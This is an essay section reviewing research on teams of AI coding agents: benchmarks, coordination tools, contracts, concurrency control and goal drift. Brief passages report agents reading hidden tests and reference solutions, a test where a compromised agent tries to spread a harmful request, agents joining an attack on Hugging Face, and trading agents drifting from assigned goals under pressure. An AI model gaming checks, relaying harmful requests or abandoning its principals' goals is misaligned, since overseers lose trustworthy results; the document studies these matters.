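### Human teams and larger teams in CooperBench

Brooks used his count to argue that managers cannot always shorten a project by adding people. In the title essay of *The Mythical Man-Month*, he accepts that more people can shorten work such as picking cotton, which requires no communication. But he argues that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because the newcomers need training and someone has to divide the work again.

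Khatua and colleagues take a more favourable view of human teams. They write that for people, unlike their agents, "adding teammates typically improves rather than diminishes productivity", but they cite no study for this and tested no human pairs. Both views could be right, since a second programmer can raise a team's total output while lowering output per person. We can't predict from either view how people would do on CooperBench, because the benchmark measures whether both features work, not how soon they are ready.

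Khatua and colleagues also tried larger teams of agents on 46 tasks from three sets. Success fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30.0 per cent with four. They describe this trial in one paragraph, without naming the model or reporting how one agent working alone scored on the same tasks. None of the three rates is a whole number of successes out of 46, so the number of runs probably differed between team sizes. The two-agent rate is far above the 28 per cent that the best pairs achieved on the full benchmark, which suggests that the tasks were easier or the model was stronger.

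Success would probably fall even without coordination trouble if each extra agent added a feature that had to work. Two features that each work independently in 83 per cent of runs would both work in about 69 per cent, three would all work in 57 per cent, and four in 47 per cent. If failures instead came from pairs of agents, and each pair's work had a 68.6 per cent chance of fitting together, success would fall to 32 per cent with three agents and 10 per cent with four. The observed rates lie between these two predictions, so the extra features alone do not seem to explain the decline.

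### Five arrangements on six kinds of task

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made a much broader comparison, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, the agents have no contact, and the system joins their answers together without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator divides the work and checks the results.
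- In a decentralised team, all the agents debate with each other.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets workers exchange some messages directly.

The researchers gave teams and single agents the same prompts, tools and total number of steps, so each member of a team had fewer steps than an agent working alone. The table gives success rates averaged over the models.

| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
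|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | Centralised, 63% | Independent, 55% |
| Web research | 32% | Decentralised, 35% | Independent, 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | Decentralised, 66% | Independent, 56% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | Independent, 35% | Centralised, 28% |
| Fixing issues in real software | 52% | Hybrid, 51% | Independent, 44% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | Hybrid, 35% | Independent, 17% |

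In the financial tasks, one agent could read news about regulation while another searched company filings and a third examined the effects on operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving six blocks into the crafting grid and crafting the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The first two jobs were pointless because looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory.

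Teams did 39 to 70 per cent worse than the single agent on the Minecraft tasks, which come from the PlanCraft benchmark. People often quote these figures as a general result about teams of agents, and some credit them to CooperBench. Khatua and colleagues repeat them without mentioning PlanCraft, but attribute them to a paper by Su and colleagues about training agents. The figures match those of Kim and colleagues, who report them only for PlanCraft. Teams did 2 to 15 per cent worse on the software issues, which are the closest of the six to the subject here. Each combination of model and arrangement attempted only 20 issues, so each result is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way, and the smaller losses may be due to chance.

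Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to their results and concluded that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. This makes sense, because a team can't improve much on an agent that is already nearly perfect. But the 45 per cent figure is a rough guide at best, because it comes from only six kinds of task. On the office tasks, for example, single agents scored 63 per cent and decentralised teams still did slightly better.

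Despite their equal budgets, single agents and centralised teams cannot have used the same number of tokens. Both succeeded in about 46 per cent of tasks overall, but the researchers report three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens for single agents. The limit may have covered the agents' reasoning but not all of the text that the teams exchanged.

### How errors spread through a team

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. They estimated these figures from the records of the runs, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures caused, not of the number of wrong answers. Independent teams failed about 1.2 times as often as single agents (63 per cent of tasks against 53 per cent).

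An orchestrator can still stop errors from spreading, because it compares the workers' results before combining them. In 16 to 25 per cent of cases, single agents left out a fact they had already established. Centralised teams did so in 8 per cent. But more links between agents brought more coordination failures, such as misread messages and clashing assignments. The rate of these failures was 1.8 per cent in centralised teams and 12.4 per cent in hybrid teams, whose workers could also write to each other.

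### Combining information that no single agent has

A team might be most useful when a problem is too large for one agent's context window. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 30 computing tasks, dividing each task's data equally among 2 to 100 agents. The agents had to communicate to find the answer, and a run succeeded only if every agent submitted the correct one. Each agent's share stayed the same size, so the total data grew with the team. For comparison, a single agent received all the data at once.

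In the easiest tasks, such as finding the largest number, each agent can report one result to a collector. In the middle group of tasks, such as computing running totals, each agent mainly needs information from its neighbours. In the hardest tasks, such as sorting all the numbers, any agent may need data from any other. The table shows success rates for GPT-OSS-120B, one of three open-weight models in the study, with the single agent's rate first.

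| Agents sharing the data | Collecting results | Passing to neighbours | Exchanging with everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% alone, 82% as a team | 90% alone, 62% as a team | 80% alone, 41% as a team |
| 10 | 77% alone, 51% as a team | 73% alone, 22% as a team | 60% alone, 9% as a team |
| 50 | 33% alone, 18% as a team | 30% alone, 6% as a team | 27% alone, 0% as a team |
| 100 | 20% alone, 10% as a team | 13% alone, 5% as a team | 10% alone, 0% as a team |

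The single agent also struggled as the data grew, but it did better than the team at every data size, even the largest, where a team should have had its best chance. The teams often chose a sensible communication pattern without instructions. When 20 agents looked for the largest number, for example, almost all of them sent their results to the same agent. On the hardest tasks, however, having such a leader made success less likely, because the leader could not process everything it received. The planner had the same bottleneck, but here it came from the amount of material rather than the number of links.

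In a sample of about 300 runs, Liu and colleagues found that agents submitted answers too early in 37 per cent of them. In one run, an agent in a team of 100 answered after hearing from only 28 others. Agents submitted different answers from one another in 30 per cent of runs, and in 29 per cent an agent had all the data but miscalculated. Some runs had more than one of these problems.

The conference slides for *Position* attribute the early answers to missing synchronisation barriers, points where every agent must wait for the others. Liu and colleagues found such barriers in successful runs but did not test whether adding them would help. Stale information is also more likely in larger teams. If each of the other agents has a 1 per cent chance of changing a particular file while one agent is reasoning, the chance that at least one of them changes it is 3 per cent in a team of 4 and 63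 per cent in a team of 100.

*Silo-Bench* is further from ordinary programming than the other experiments. A coding team would normally run a script to sort numbers, and because the team delivers one program, one agent's wrong answer doesn't necessarily make the result wrong. The experiment most closely resembles a project too large for any one agent to read in full.

### How much agents communicate

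Brooks's formula counts possible conversations, but agents may not need them all. Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, recorded every message and most file operations in 1,902 runs of coding teams, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the first of two main tasks, the distributed task, agents had different parts of one function's specification and had to piece it together. In the chained task, each agent wrote one or more consecutive steps of a calculation and had to agree with its neighbours on what passed between them. The researchers varied the team's size, whether one agent's prompt named it coordinator, and whether the agents could, or had to, coordinate through shared files.

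As teams on the distributed task grew from two agents to eight, the number of possible pairs rose from 1 to 28, and messages per run rose from about 6 to 71. Much of this increase came from agents contacting each other for the first time, mostly early in the run. On a longer chain of 16 steps, teams of 8 and 16 agents both sent about 47 messages, although the number of possible pairs rose from 28 to 120. The larger teams wrote less to individual partners and more to the whole group. Brooks's formula, which grows with the square of team size, is therefore a poor predictor of messages in large teams whose members mostly need to deal with their neighbours.

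Extra agents could still be a burden. The specification in the distributed task had only four parts, so four members of an eight-agent team began with no part of it. They sent 62 per cent of all the messages, because they had to ask the others for everything.

Requiring eight agents to coordinate through files reduced the text they produced by about 42 per cent on the distributed task. An agent writes a file only once but has to repeat a direct message for each recipient. On the chained task, the same rule increased the text by 10 per cent, because the agents already passed their work on in files.

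Naming a coordinator had no clear benefit. In one version of the distributed task, two agents received contradictory rules about whether an order for zero items was valid. Four-agent teams solved it in 8 of 10 runs with a coordinator and 12 of 20 without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Messages did not concentrate on the coordinator either, whereas in Kim and colleagues' centralised teams the system routed all communication through the orchestrator. Giving an agent the title of coordinator in a prompt may therefore be too weak a form of hierarchy.

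Team size had its clearest effect on a chain of eight steps for computing invoices. Teams of two and four agents succeeded in 9 of 10 runs, but teams of eight failed all 10. Each time, the agents responsible for the last two steps disagreed about whether to round amounts at each step or once at the end. For example, two amounts of 1.004 come to 2.00 if the program rounds each one before adding, but 2.01 if it rounds only the total. In teams of four, one agent handled both steps, so this disagreement could not arise. The teams of eight discussed rounding in every run but never settled it, even though their instructions contained the answer.

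In the main runs, agents found and read the hidden tests and the reference solution, so those success rates may be too high. Destefanis and Aste repeated the most important comparisons in 244 runs where agents could not access these files. The findings about coordinators and shared files held.

### A thousand agents rebuild a program

Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agensh*, found that larger teams did better, in tests with up to 1,024 agents and no planner. Every agent receives the same prompt apart from its identification number. Each agent looks at what others have done, announces a task in a shared log, writes and tests the code, and merges it into a common repository before choosing another task. If two agents claim the same task, they are supposed to resolve the conflict by direct message.

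The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol on the five hardest tasks from ProgramBench, in which agents must rebuild existing software from scratch in six hours without internet access. The tasks included the video tool FFmpeg, the programming language PHP and the document converter pandoc. On average, one agent's program passed 19.3 per cent of the tests, compared with 20.7 per cent for 8 agents, 26.5 for 32 and 28.8 for 128. On pandoc alone, the pass rate rose from 33.9 per cent with one agent to 50.9 with 128 and 55.1 with 1,024.

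Larger teams were also faster. On pandoc, 128 agents passed 30 per cent of the tests within half an hour, while a single agent had not reached that level after two hours.

These gains required much more work, since 128 agents can put in 768 agent-hours in six hours, while one agent can put in 6. The comparison therefore shows what a larger team can achieve by a deadline, but not whether it uses the same amount of computing better than one agent running for longer. The first eight agents added only 1.4 percentage points on average, and on pandoc the last 896 added 4.1.

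The shared log avoids thousands of separate conversations, but the software forwards every new entry to all the other agents. If 1,024 agents each posted ten entries of 50 tokens, every agent would receive more than 500,000 tokens. Zhan and colleagues also describe agents taking on roles that nobody had assigned. In the largest team, several specialised in merging other agents' work. An agent with finished code could ask some of them to merge it and hand the code to the first that replied. This spreads a planner's job over many agents, but the researchers only give examples of such behaviour. They don't show how common it was or how much it contributed to the scores.

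ODSC's *Scaling Inference Compute with Coding Agent Teams* announces another study of large codebases. Nouha Dziri of Cohere Labs tested whether a coordinated team could get around the limit of a single context window. The announcement promises important results but gives no scores, so it is not yet evidence for either side.

### Why some teams gain and others lose

Part of the disagreement comes from scoring. Zhan and colleagues give credit for every test that passes, while Khatua and colleagues count a run as a failure if any feature fails. Small chances of failure add up over a whole program, so a team can complete more of the program than a single agent and still almost never finish it. None of the average scores in *Agensh* is close to the score for a complete program.

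The tasks also differ in how well they divide. Agents building a document converter can work on several formats at once. Khatua and colleagues deliberately chose features that touch the same code, and each step in PlanCraft depends on the one before. In the invoice chain, the same task went from nine successes in ten to none when a boundary fell between two steps that had to round the same way, so how a project is divided can matter as much as the project itself.

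Experiments comparing teams with single agents differ in what they hold fixed. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) compares spending a fixed amount of computing on one stronger agent with spreading it over several. Kim and colleagues tried to hold the budget equal, and their teams did no better than single agents when averaged over all tasks and arrangements. Zhan and colleagues fixed the time and let the amount of computing grow. Someone with a deadline and plenty of money may reasonably prefer a large team for a project even if someone paying by the token should use one agent for it.

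The effect of model differences is harder to separate from other factors. Kim and colleagues used models from 2025 and earlier, while *Agensh* used a much stronger one, but the tasks and the kind of team also differed. In Kim and colleagues' study, stronger models did better in every arrangement. If the 45 per cent rule holds even roughly, a team also adds less on any given task when the model is stronger, so the gains from using a team should shift to harder projects such as those in ProgramBench.

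How teams merge their work may matter more than whether they have a leader. In CooperBench, a tool merged the pairs' code only once, at the end. The agents in *Agensh* merged after every piece of work, resolved the conflicts themselves and built on the result. A leader may still help, since the CooperBench pairs that beat a single agent in May had one. To find out how much frequent merging contributes, researchers would have to vary only how often agents merge and keep the model, tasks and budget the same.

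## Trials of methods for keeping agents in agreement

Frequent merging keeps the agents' copies of the code similar, but between merges an agent can still repeat a teammate's work or break a promise. Developers have tried several remedies, from simple records of who is doing what to changes in how they train the models.

### Records of who does what

*Before the Pull Request* (Sarkar, 2026) tested grite, a record-keeping tool that Sarkar built. Grite stores the agents' task records inside the project's Git repository. An agent can take a lease on a task, a lock that expires after a set time so that a crashed agent doesn't hold it forever. The tool logs every claim, refusal and completion.

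The experiment compared three arrangements in which up to 32 agents chose tasks from a fixed pool. Without coordination, each agent picked any task. With locks alone, an agent had to obtain a lease on a task first and back off if another agent held it. In the third arrangement, agents also looked up which tasks their teammates had completed and skipped them. The table shows the results for 32 agents.

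| Arrangement | Completed work that repeated a teammate's | Conflicting edits | Different tasks completed per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 78% | 410 | 2.33 |
| Locks only | 64% | 138 | 3.84 |
| Locks and completion records | 0% | 48 | 8.00 |

Most of the repeated work remained when agents used only locks, because a lock shows only that an agent is currently working on a task. Suppose the storage agent in the recipe app locks the task of converting ounces to grams, writes the function and releases the lock. An hour later, the screen agent finds the task unlocked and writes the function again.

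Locks also make agents wait. In a separate run with more competition for tasks, Sarkar counted 128 cases in which an agent using only locks was repeatedly refused. Adding completion records reduced this to 12, because agents no longer queued for finished work.

These agents were simple scripts working through abstract tasks. A script programmed to skip completed tasks will skip them, so the zero in the table follows almost directly from the design. Language models may be less consistent. They can ignore a lease, which is only advisory in grite, or fail to record that they have finished, as teammates in Anthropic's agent teams sometimes do. Sarkar plans to repeat the study with language models and concludes for now that agents need both locks and completion records. But no arrangement used records without locks, so the experiment can't show that the locks were necessary.

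### One document that every agent edits

Agents might need fewer records if they could watch each other's code appear. In *CodeCRDT*, Pugachev (2025) had agents write in one live document, as people do in an online text editor. The document is a conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT), so all copies become identical once they have received the same edits, in any order. If two agents insert text on the same line, the document keeps both insertions and orders them by a fixed rule.

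One agent first writes an outline of the program with a placeholder for each missing part. Up to five others then fill in the placeholders, claiming each one as follows:

1. The agent finds a placeholder that nobody has claimed.
2. It writes its own name next to it.
3. It waits 50 milliseconds for other agents' edits to arrive.
4. It reads the name again, and starts work only if the name is still its own.

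When two agents claim the same placeholder, every copy of the document eventually shows the same winner. Pugachev's proof that at most one agent will therefore do the work assumes that competing claims arrive while an agent waits before checking who won. But half of all edits took 50 milliseconds or more to arrive, and one in twenty took at least 200. If another agent's winning claim is still on its way when an agent checks, the agent sees its own name and both start writing. A fixed wait is safe only if delays have a known limit, as the consensus theorems would suggest. Waiting a full second would make such clashes much rarer and add very little to the time the agents spend writing.

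The 600 trials used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to build six small web applications, such as a tic-tac-toe game and a dashboard. Pugachev ran the system 50 times per application with agents working in sequence and 50 times with them working in parallel. In every run, the agents' copies of the text ended up identical, but identical copies can still contain a broken program. For example, if the interface and screen agents both add a function called `formatQuantity`, every copy will contain both clashing functions.

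A manual inspection of 60 runs found such semantic conflicts at a rate of about 5 to 10 per cent. If this is the share of runs with a conflict, it represents only three to six runs, which is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from 1 to 20 per cent. Pugachev also gives figures of 20 per cent for simple tasks and 80 per cent for complex ones. These can't be the conflict rates for each kind of task, because the overall rate would then be at least 20 per cent. They may instead be the shares of the conflicts that occurred in simple and complex tasks.

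Parallel work took 13 per cent longer on average, ranging from 21 per cent faster for tic-tac-toe to 39 per cent slower for a program that animates algorithms. On the three slower tasks, the parallel agents also wrote 82 to 189 per cent more code. Pugachev attributes the delay to this extra code and not to coordination, since the agents took less time per character on five of the six tasks. But the extra code may be a coordination problem if each agent adds checks and helper functions that a single author would have written once and reused.

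Sonnet 4.5 also graded the programs, without any human grades for comparison. Its average mark for code quality was 17.1 out of 20 when agents worked in sequence and 15.8 when they worked in parallel, while its mark for runtime performance rose from 11.1 to 13.8. Both groups used the shared document, so the trials don't show whether it prevents more disagreement than messages or separate copies would.

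### Commitments that software can check

In CooperBench, agents often knew what a partner had promised and still wrote code that didn't fit. To address this, *AECP* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon's AWS AI Labs, replaces all free-form messages between agents with structured records called artifacts. The software that runs the agents, called the harness, can act on these records.

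A knowledge artifact contains a finding about part of the code, for example that a function returns nothing when a user doesn't exist. When another agent opens that code, the harness shows it the finding. The agent that made the finding can attach a small test, in which case the harness shares the finding only if the test doesn't refute it. A contract artifact contains a commitment about how other parts of the program can use a function or class. The following steps trace one commitment through the recipe app, assuming the agents write it in Python, the language of all the study's tasks.

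1. The interface agent commits to a function `get_quantity` that returns a whole number. The harness records this as a contract.
2. The harness creates a stub, a placeholder function with the right name and inputs that produces an error if anyone runs it. The screen agent can now write the shopping list without waiting for the real function, and it registers as a user of `get_quantity`.
3. The interface agent writes the real function but makes it return text. When it submits the code, a checker compares it with the contract without running it. If the function's type label says "text", or if it contains a line such as `return "200"`, the checker rejects the code and names the broken commitment.
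4. The interface agent can correct the function or revise the contract. Suppose it changes the contract to text, to allow for "a pinch". The harness notifies the screen agent and won't let it finish until it has read the new contract and registered again.

The shopping list could still show 200200 grams of flour. If the function has no type label and returns whatever the storage code gives it, the checker can't determine whether the result will be a number or text, and accepts it. After a revision, the harness makes the screen agent read the new contract, but the agent has to adapt its own code. The checker examines the function that the contract describes, not how the screen agent adds up the results. Xue and colleagues leave such behaviour to the agents' tests.

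The trial used five models and three collections of tasks, in which agents had to build a Python library or project from a written description. Each team had three workers, and all the teams started from the same plan for each task. On average, the teams with artifacts passed 52 per cent of the hidden tests, compared with 47 per cent for a single agent. The reported relative gains imply about 41 per cent for teams that exchanged free messages, and 48 per cent for teams whose members worked on separate copies until a manager merged and tested them.

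The artifact teams also finished 17 per cent faster than the messaging teams and 25 per cent faster than the teams with a manager, but they used 46 per cent more tokens than a single agent. Their lead over a single agent depended on the model. With Claude Opus 4.8, the artifact teams scored 0.70 and the single agent 0.71 on one collection, and 0.68 and 0.65 on another. These differences were no larger than the normal variation between runs. With Claude Sonnet 5, the teams scored 0.66 and the single agent 0.55 on the first collection.

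Changes to agreed interfaces were common. In runs on 104 tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, at least one revision affected another agent in 62 per cent of tasks, and the checker found a broken commitment in 54 per cent. A specification written at the start would therefore often have gone out of date, even though a leader had planned every project. In the same setting, Xue and colleagues measured token use as they added the artifacts to the system with a manager. A shared workspace with knowledge artifacts reduced it from 12.3 to 9.2 million tokens, and adding contracts reduced it to 8.0 million. The comparison doesn't show how much each kind of artifact improved the programs.

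In 20 test cases, the researchers also told one agent to pass a harmful request to its teammates. The request reached another agent in 19 cases when agents could send free messages and in none when they used artifacts instead. The compromised agent tried to send ordinary messages, so the test doesn't show what would happen if it hid the request in an artifact.

### Coordination as concurrency control

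When the interface agent changes a contract, the screen agent's earlier reading of it goes out of date. The ICML 2026 paper *Position* argues that many apparent failures of communication arise this way, and that database designers solved similar problems decades ago with concurrency control, the rules for programs that use the same data at the same time. Their strictest common standard, serialisability, requires the result to be one that the agents could have produced by working one after another in some order.

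Besides decisions based on stale information, the paper describes lost updates, in which one agent saves a file and overwrites another's changes without noticing. A correction can also arrive after a teammate has begun to carry out the original plan. Language models are especially prone to these errors because they may reason for minutes, while tools can change a file in milliseconds.

Serialisability suggests asking of any failure whether it would have occurred if the agents had worked in sequence, each starting from the latest code. The price cache that another agent's function bypassed would not have been bypassed in that case, because the second agent would have seen it. A single hand-off recovered most of what Mediratta and colleagues' agents lost by working in parallel, which supports the paper's view of agents that change the same code.

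It explains failures of shared understanding less well. In most of the failed CooperBench runs that Khatua and colleagues examined, the agents had received the necessary information but mishandled it. The agent that wrongly made two of Sentry's programs exchange plain text was working alone. If all three recipe agents believe that every ingredient has an exact weight, they will reject the grandmother's pinch of salt no matter what order they work in.

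The paper also groups different problems together as concurrency failures. It attributes 67.1 per cent of failures in *Silo-Bench* to concurrency by adding the rates of early answers and conflicting answers, although a run could have more than one problem. Each agent's share of the data in that benchmark never changed, so an agent that answered too early had incomplete information, not outdated information. A rule that makes every agent wait would help, but calling early answers a concurrency problem uses the term more broadly than the paper's own examples, in which files change while an agent is reasoning. The paper does limit its main claim to agents that read or modify shared, changeable information.

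### Locks, restarts and repairs

In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the classical database methods with a new one designed for agents. They tested them on office tasks and the administration of a computer cluster rather than ordinary programming. In one case, the first agent had to replace a faulty version of a program in every service that ran it. The second had to create a trial copy of one of those services, using the version that service was running. The first agent listed the services before the copy existed, and the second read the version before the first replaced it. Both reported success, but the trial copy contained the faulty version. This would not have happened if either agent had finished before the other started.

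A locking system makes agents reserve whatever they read or change until they finish. Agents tend to read widely at the start, so two agents may soon each need to change something the other has reserved. They then wait for each other until the software restarts one of them. The other classical method, optimistic control, lets agents work freely and checks for conflicts before accepting their results. If there is a conflict, an agent has to redo its task.

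Lyu and colleagues instead fix the agents' order in advance. If an agent changes something that a later agent in this order has already read, the software sends the later agent the new value. That agent decides whether the change matters and repairs only the affected part of its work. The software can also undo changes that took effect in the wrong order, because each tool prepares a way to reverse an action before carrying it out. In the example, the second agent learned that the version had changed and updated its trial copy without rebuilding the rest.

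| Method | Time in this example | Correct result? |
|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 seconds | Yes |
| Parallel, no coordination | 31.8 seconds | No |
| Parallel with locks | 53.1 seconds | Yes |
| Parallel with a check and restart | 63.7 seconds | Yes |
| Parallel with warnings and repair | 32.8 seconds | Yes |

Across ten such pairs of tasks, agents without coordination succeeded in 13 per cent of trials. Warnings and repair brought correctness to within 5 per cent of working in sequence, at 1.4 times the speed and with 15 per cent more tokens. Locks were only 4 per cent faster than working in sequence. Restarts were 7 per cent slower and used 83 per cent more tokens. The researchers had designed every pair to conflict, so restarts would probably do better where agents rarely touch the same things.

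The new method depends on the model's judgement, and in 5 of 100 trials an agent misjudged whether a warning mattered. The tools must also declare everything they read or change and be able to undo their changes, which would take considerable work for a coding agent that can run any command. For irreversible actions, such as sending an email, the software makes an agent wait until every agent before it in the order has finished.

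Coding teams more often work in separate copies of the code and check the copies when merging them. *Position* cites results for one such system, CAID, in which agents with separate copies scored 63.3 per cent, compared with 55.5 per cent for agents sharing one folder and 57.2 per cent for a single agent. But in the study by Xue and colleagues, the teams with a manager followed CAID's design and did worse than the teams that used artifacts in a shared folder. Sharing a folder may be harmful mainly when agents aren't warned about changes that affect them.

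Better models might make some of these methods unnecessary. But the paper on concurrency control argues that as a team grows, some conflict becomes almost certain however good the model is. This is plausible for a large team working on one codebase. Even so, a conflict need not ruin the project, and a better model may avoid or repair more of them. A second ICML position paper, *Position: Stop Hardcoding Multi-Agent Workflows That General Agents Will Outgrow*, warns that fixed roles and divisions of work suit only the models developers designed them for.

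One result from the artifact study supports this warning. When the leader could choose the number of workers, it used only one worker for 39 of 104 tasks. The average score stayed at 0.66, and the average time fell by 19 per cent. The warning applies less to a type checker or a list of finished tasks, because these remain correct when a model improves.

### One agent writes, others advise

Another method is to avoid having agents write in parallel. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) describes how Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, mostly lets one agent write while others help it. Ten months earlier, Yan had advised most developers not to build multi-agent systems, because every edit contains unstated decisions about style, coding patterns and unusual inputs, and agents that write at the same time may make incompatible ones. In the recipe app, the interface agent chose between numbers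 and text as it wrote the code, without being asked to choose. A contract would have helped only if the agent had recognised that choice as something to agree on.

Yan reports that this objection to parallel writers still holds, but other uses of several agents now work. In the first, a separate agent reviews each pull request (a proposed set of changes) before a person sees it. It finds an average of two bugs per pull request, about 58 per cent of them severe. The writing agent then decides which findings to act on, given what the user asked for. The two agents may repeat this several times, which can take a long time.

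The reviewer did best when it had seen none of the writing agent's earlier context. Yan suggests that models reason better with less text in their context windows, and that a reviewer without the original instructions is freer to object to what the user requested, such as an insecure design. But a reviewer that sees only code can't tell that the woman wanted her shopping list to leave out what is already in her cupboard, so the writing agent still has to represent her wishes.

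Cognition also lets a cheaper model consult a more capable one. This worked poorly with its own SWE-1.5 model, which was bad at recognising when it needed help and what to request. It worked better between leading models such as Claude and GPT, where each could handle the problems it was best at. Sharing the whole context with the adviser usually worked better than sharing selected parts, because the weaker model might leave out something important.

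For larger projects, a manager agent divides the work among several worker agents. At first, managers gave overly detailed orders about code they didn't know well, and assumed the workers had information that only the managers had seen. The workers didn't pass on discoveries that affected their teammates. Yan says Cognition had to work on each of these problems separately and is still improving the system. The post doesn't explain how one agent still does all the writing in this arrangement, which seems closer to a planner with workers than to a single writer with advisers.

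This is a developer's account of its own products, without a controlled comparison. The bug count shows that a second look is useful, even from the same model, but not how many bugs the reviewer missed, how many of its warnings were false, or whether a team of parallel writers would have done worse. In *Agensh*, 128 writing agents completed more of a program by a deadline than one agent did, which is evidence in favour of parallel writing. Yan might reply that such tasks come with tests that define success, while most real software depends more on human taste and judgement.

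### Training agents together

Many of the agents' difficulties may come from training that taught them to work alone. In the newsletter Understanding AI, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown says his company's earlier models had difficulty working with other agents because they had learned to reason by themselves, and messages interrupted their reasoning. He says OpenAI now sometimes trains its models with other agents, gives them messaging tools, and encourages them to achieve objectives jointly. Yan similarly says that models don't pass on discoveries by default because they haven't trained in settings where they needed to.

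Brown called this behaviour "a very difficult thing to train" and attributed the recent improvement mainly to models becoming more general and capable. He said he would give teamwork less than 10 per cent of the credit for the work 10,000 OpenAI agents did on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. He said most of the credit belonged to the model itself.

These statements show that OpenAI uses such training, but they don't include success rates from before and after it. A fair test would measure how well two versions of one model work alone and in teams, where the only difference between the versions is whether they trained with partners. Suppose this training raises the model's success rate from 50 to 60 per cent when it works alone and from 30 to 40 per cent when it works in pairs. The pairs have improved, but the coordination gap is still 20 percentage points, so the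 model may have become better at programming without becoming a better teammate.

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, borrows a measure from economics that could be used to test joint training. In this measure, the work of n agents is worth n^λ times the work of one, so λ = 1 means that they lose nothing by working together. According to Understanding AI, Ord estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which means that 100 agents accomplish as much as 10 to 25 would if they lost nothing. An increase in λ on the same tasks after joint training would be evidence that the training had improved teamwork. But λ also depends on how well a task divides, so an estimate for one kind of work may not apply to another.

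Joint training may also bring new risks. Agents that have learned to cooperate could adopt one another's mistakes, or follow requests from outside agents against their user's interests. Hundreds of OpenAI agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which showed that agents can also work together effectively to cause harm.

### What the methods would do for the recipe app

The trials used different tasks, models and measures of success, so their figures can't be used to rank the methods. The last column of the table instead gives an assessment of whether each method would have stopped the shopping list from showing 200200 grams of flour.

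| Method | Failure it targets | Main result | Main cost | Would it stop the flour error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locks with completion records | Two agents do the same task | Repeated work fell from 78% to 0% among scripted agents | Refused claims and waiting | No, the agents had different tasks |
| Shared live document | Agents lose edits or work from old copies | Text converged in every run, but some programs had semantic conflicts | 13% more time than working in sequence | Only if an agent reads the other's code and adapts |
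| Commitments with checks | Agents break promises or miss changes | 52% of tests passed, against about 41% with free messages | 46% more tokens than one agent | Yes, if the code reveals the wrong type |
| Warnings and repair | Agents act on outdated facts | Nearly as correct as working in sequence, and 1.4 times as fast | 15% more tokens, and tools that can undo changes | Only if the format changed after an agent had read it |
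| One writer with a reviewer | Unstated decisions clash | About two bugs found per pull request | Less parallel work and several rounds of review | Probably, because one agent writes both sides |
| Joint training | Agents ignore or fail to share information | Developers' statements, without before-and-after rates | Expensive training and possible new risks | Unknown |

A team can combine several of these methods, for example by recording finished tasks, checking commitments and having a fresh agent review the result. For this error, a test that adds the flour for two cakes in the merged app would take less work than any of them. But someone has to think of that test, and the methods are most useful for mismatches that nobody has thought to test.

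## Experiments on keeping to a goal over long runs

Agents can agree on a design at the start and lose track of it as they work, even if none of them objects to it. Suppose the woman with the recipe app tells an agent to keep every ingredient exactly as she typed it, and to convert units only for the shopping list. The agent does so at first, but its context window fills up as it adds photos, a search page and a print page. After compaction, the summary lists the finished features and the next task, importing recipes from websites, but omits the rule about her wording.

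The agent now takes the easiest route, which is to convert imported quantities to grams when it saves them. When it has to save recipes somewhere else, it copies that code. Later, a new agent takes over, reads the code and writes in the project notes that the app stores all quantities in grams. It then changes the older recipes to match, so the grandmother's pinch of salt becomes 0.4 grams.

This gradual departure from the original goal or design is called drift. Researchers have mostly studied its steps separately, and nearly always with one agent at a time.

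### A trader with an assigned goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a simulated investment fund. The instructions gave the agent one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, news articles and emails then pressed it towards a competing goal, such as profit, but never directly told it to switch. Each stock suited only one of the two goals, so the agent's purchases showed which goal it was following. The researchers measured drift as

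drift = φ(no pressure) − φ(pressure)

where φ is the share of the available money that the agent put into stocks suited to its assigned goal. If the share was 80 per cent without pressure and 60 per cent with it, the score was 0.2. Scores ran from 0 to 1, and any change in the other direction counted as 0.

In another experiment, the agent had to pursue profit for up to 64 quarters and then return to reducing emissions. Arike and colleagues also measured drift through inaction, meaning the agent's failure to sell the stocks it had bought for the temporary goal.

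| Model | Drift score under pressure, with profit as the goal | After a temporary goal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Over 0.9 | No drift in purchases in 240 runs, and slight failure to sell |
| GPT-4o | Over 0.9 | Substantial drift |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.5 to 0.6 | Almost no drift in purchases, but increasing failure to sell |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.5 to 0.6 | Substantial drift after only 16 quarters |

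The scores under pressure come from runs with plainly worded instructions. These scores were lower, between 0.25 and 0.37, when the goal was to reduce emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the worst models in one experiment and the best in the other, so a single drift score is weak evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere.

To find the cause, the researchers replaced the part of the run spent on the temporary goal with meaningless filler of the same length. Drift fell sharply in nearly every case, so distance from the original instruction was not the main problem. They then kept the messages the agent had received but replaced its replies with random sentences, and drift rose with the number of random replies. Agents seem to copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, though the statistical evidence for this was weak. If coding agents do the same, ten functions they have written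 that save values in grams could influence them more than one sentence forbidding it.

### Drift inherited from another agent

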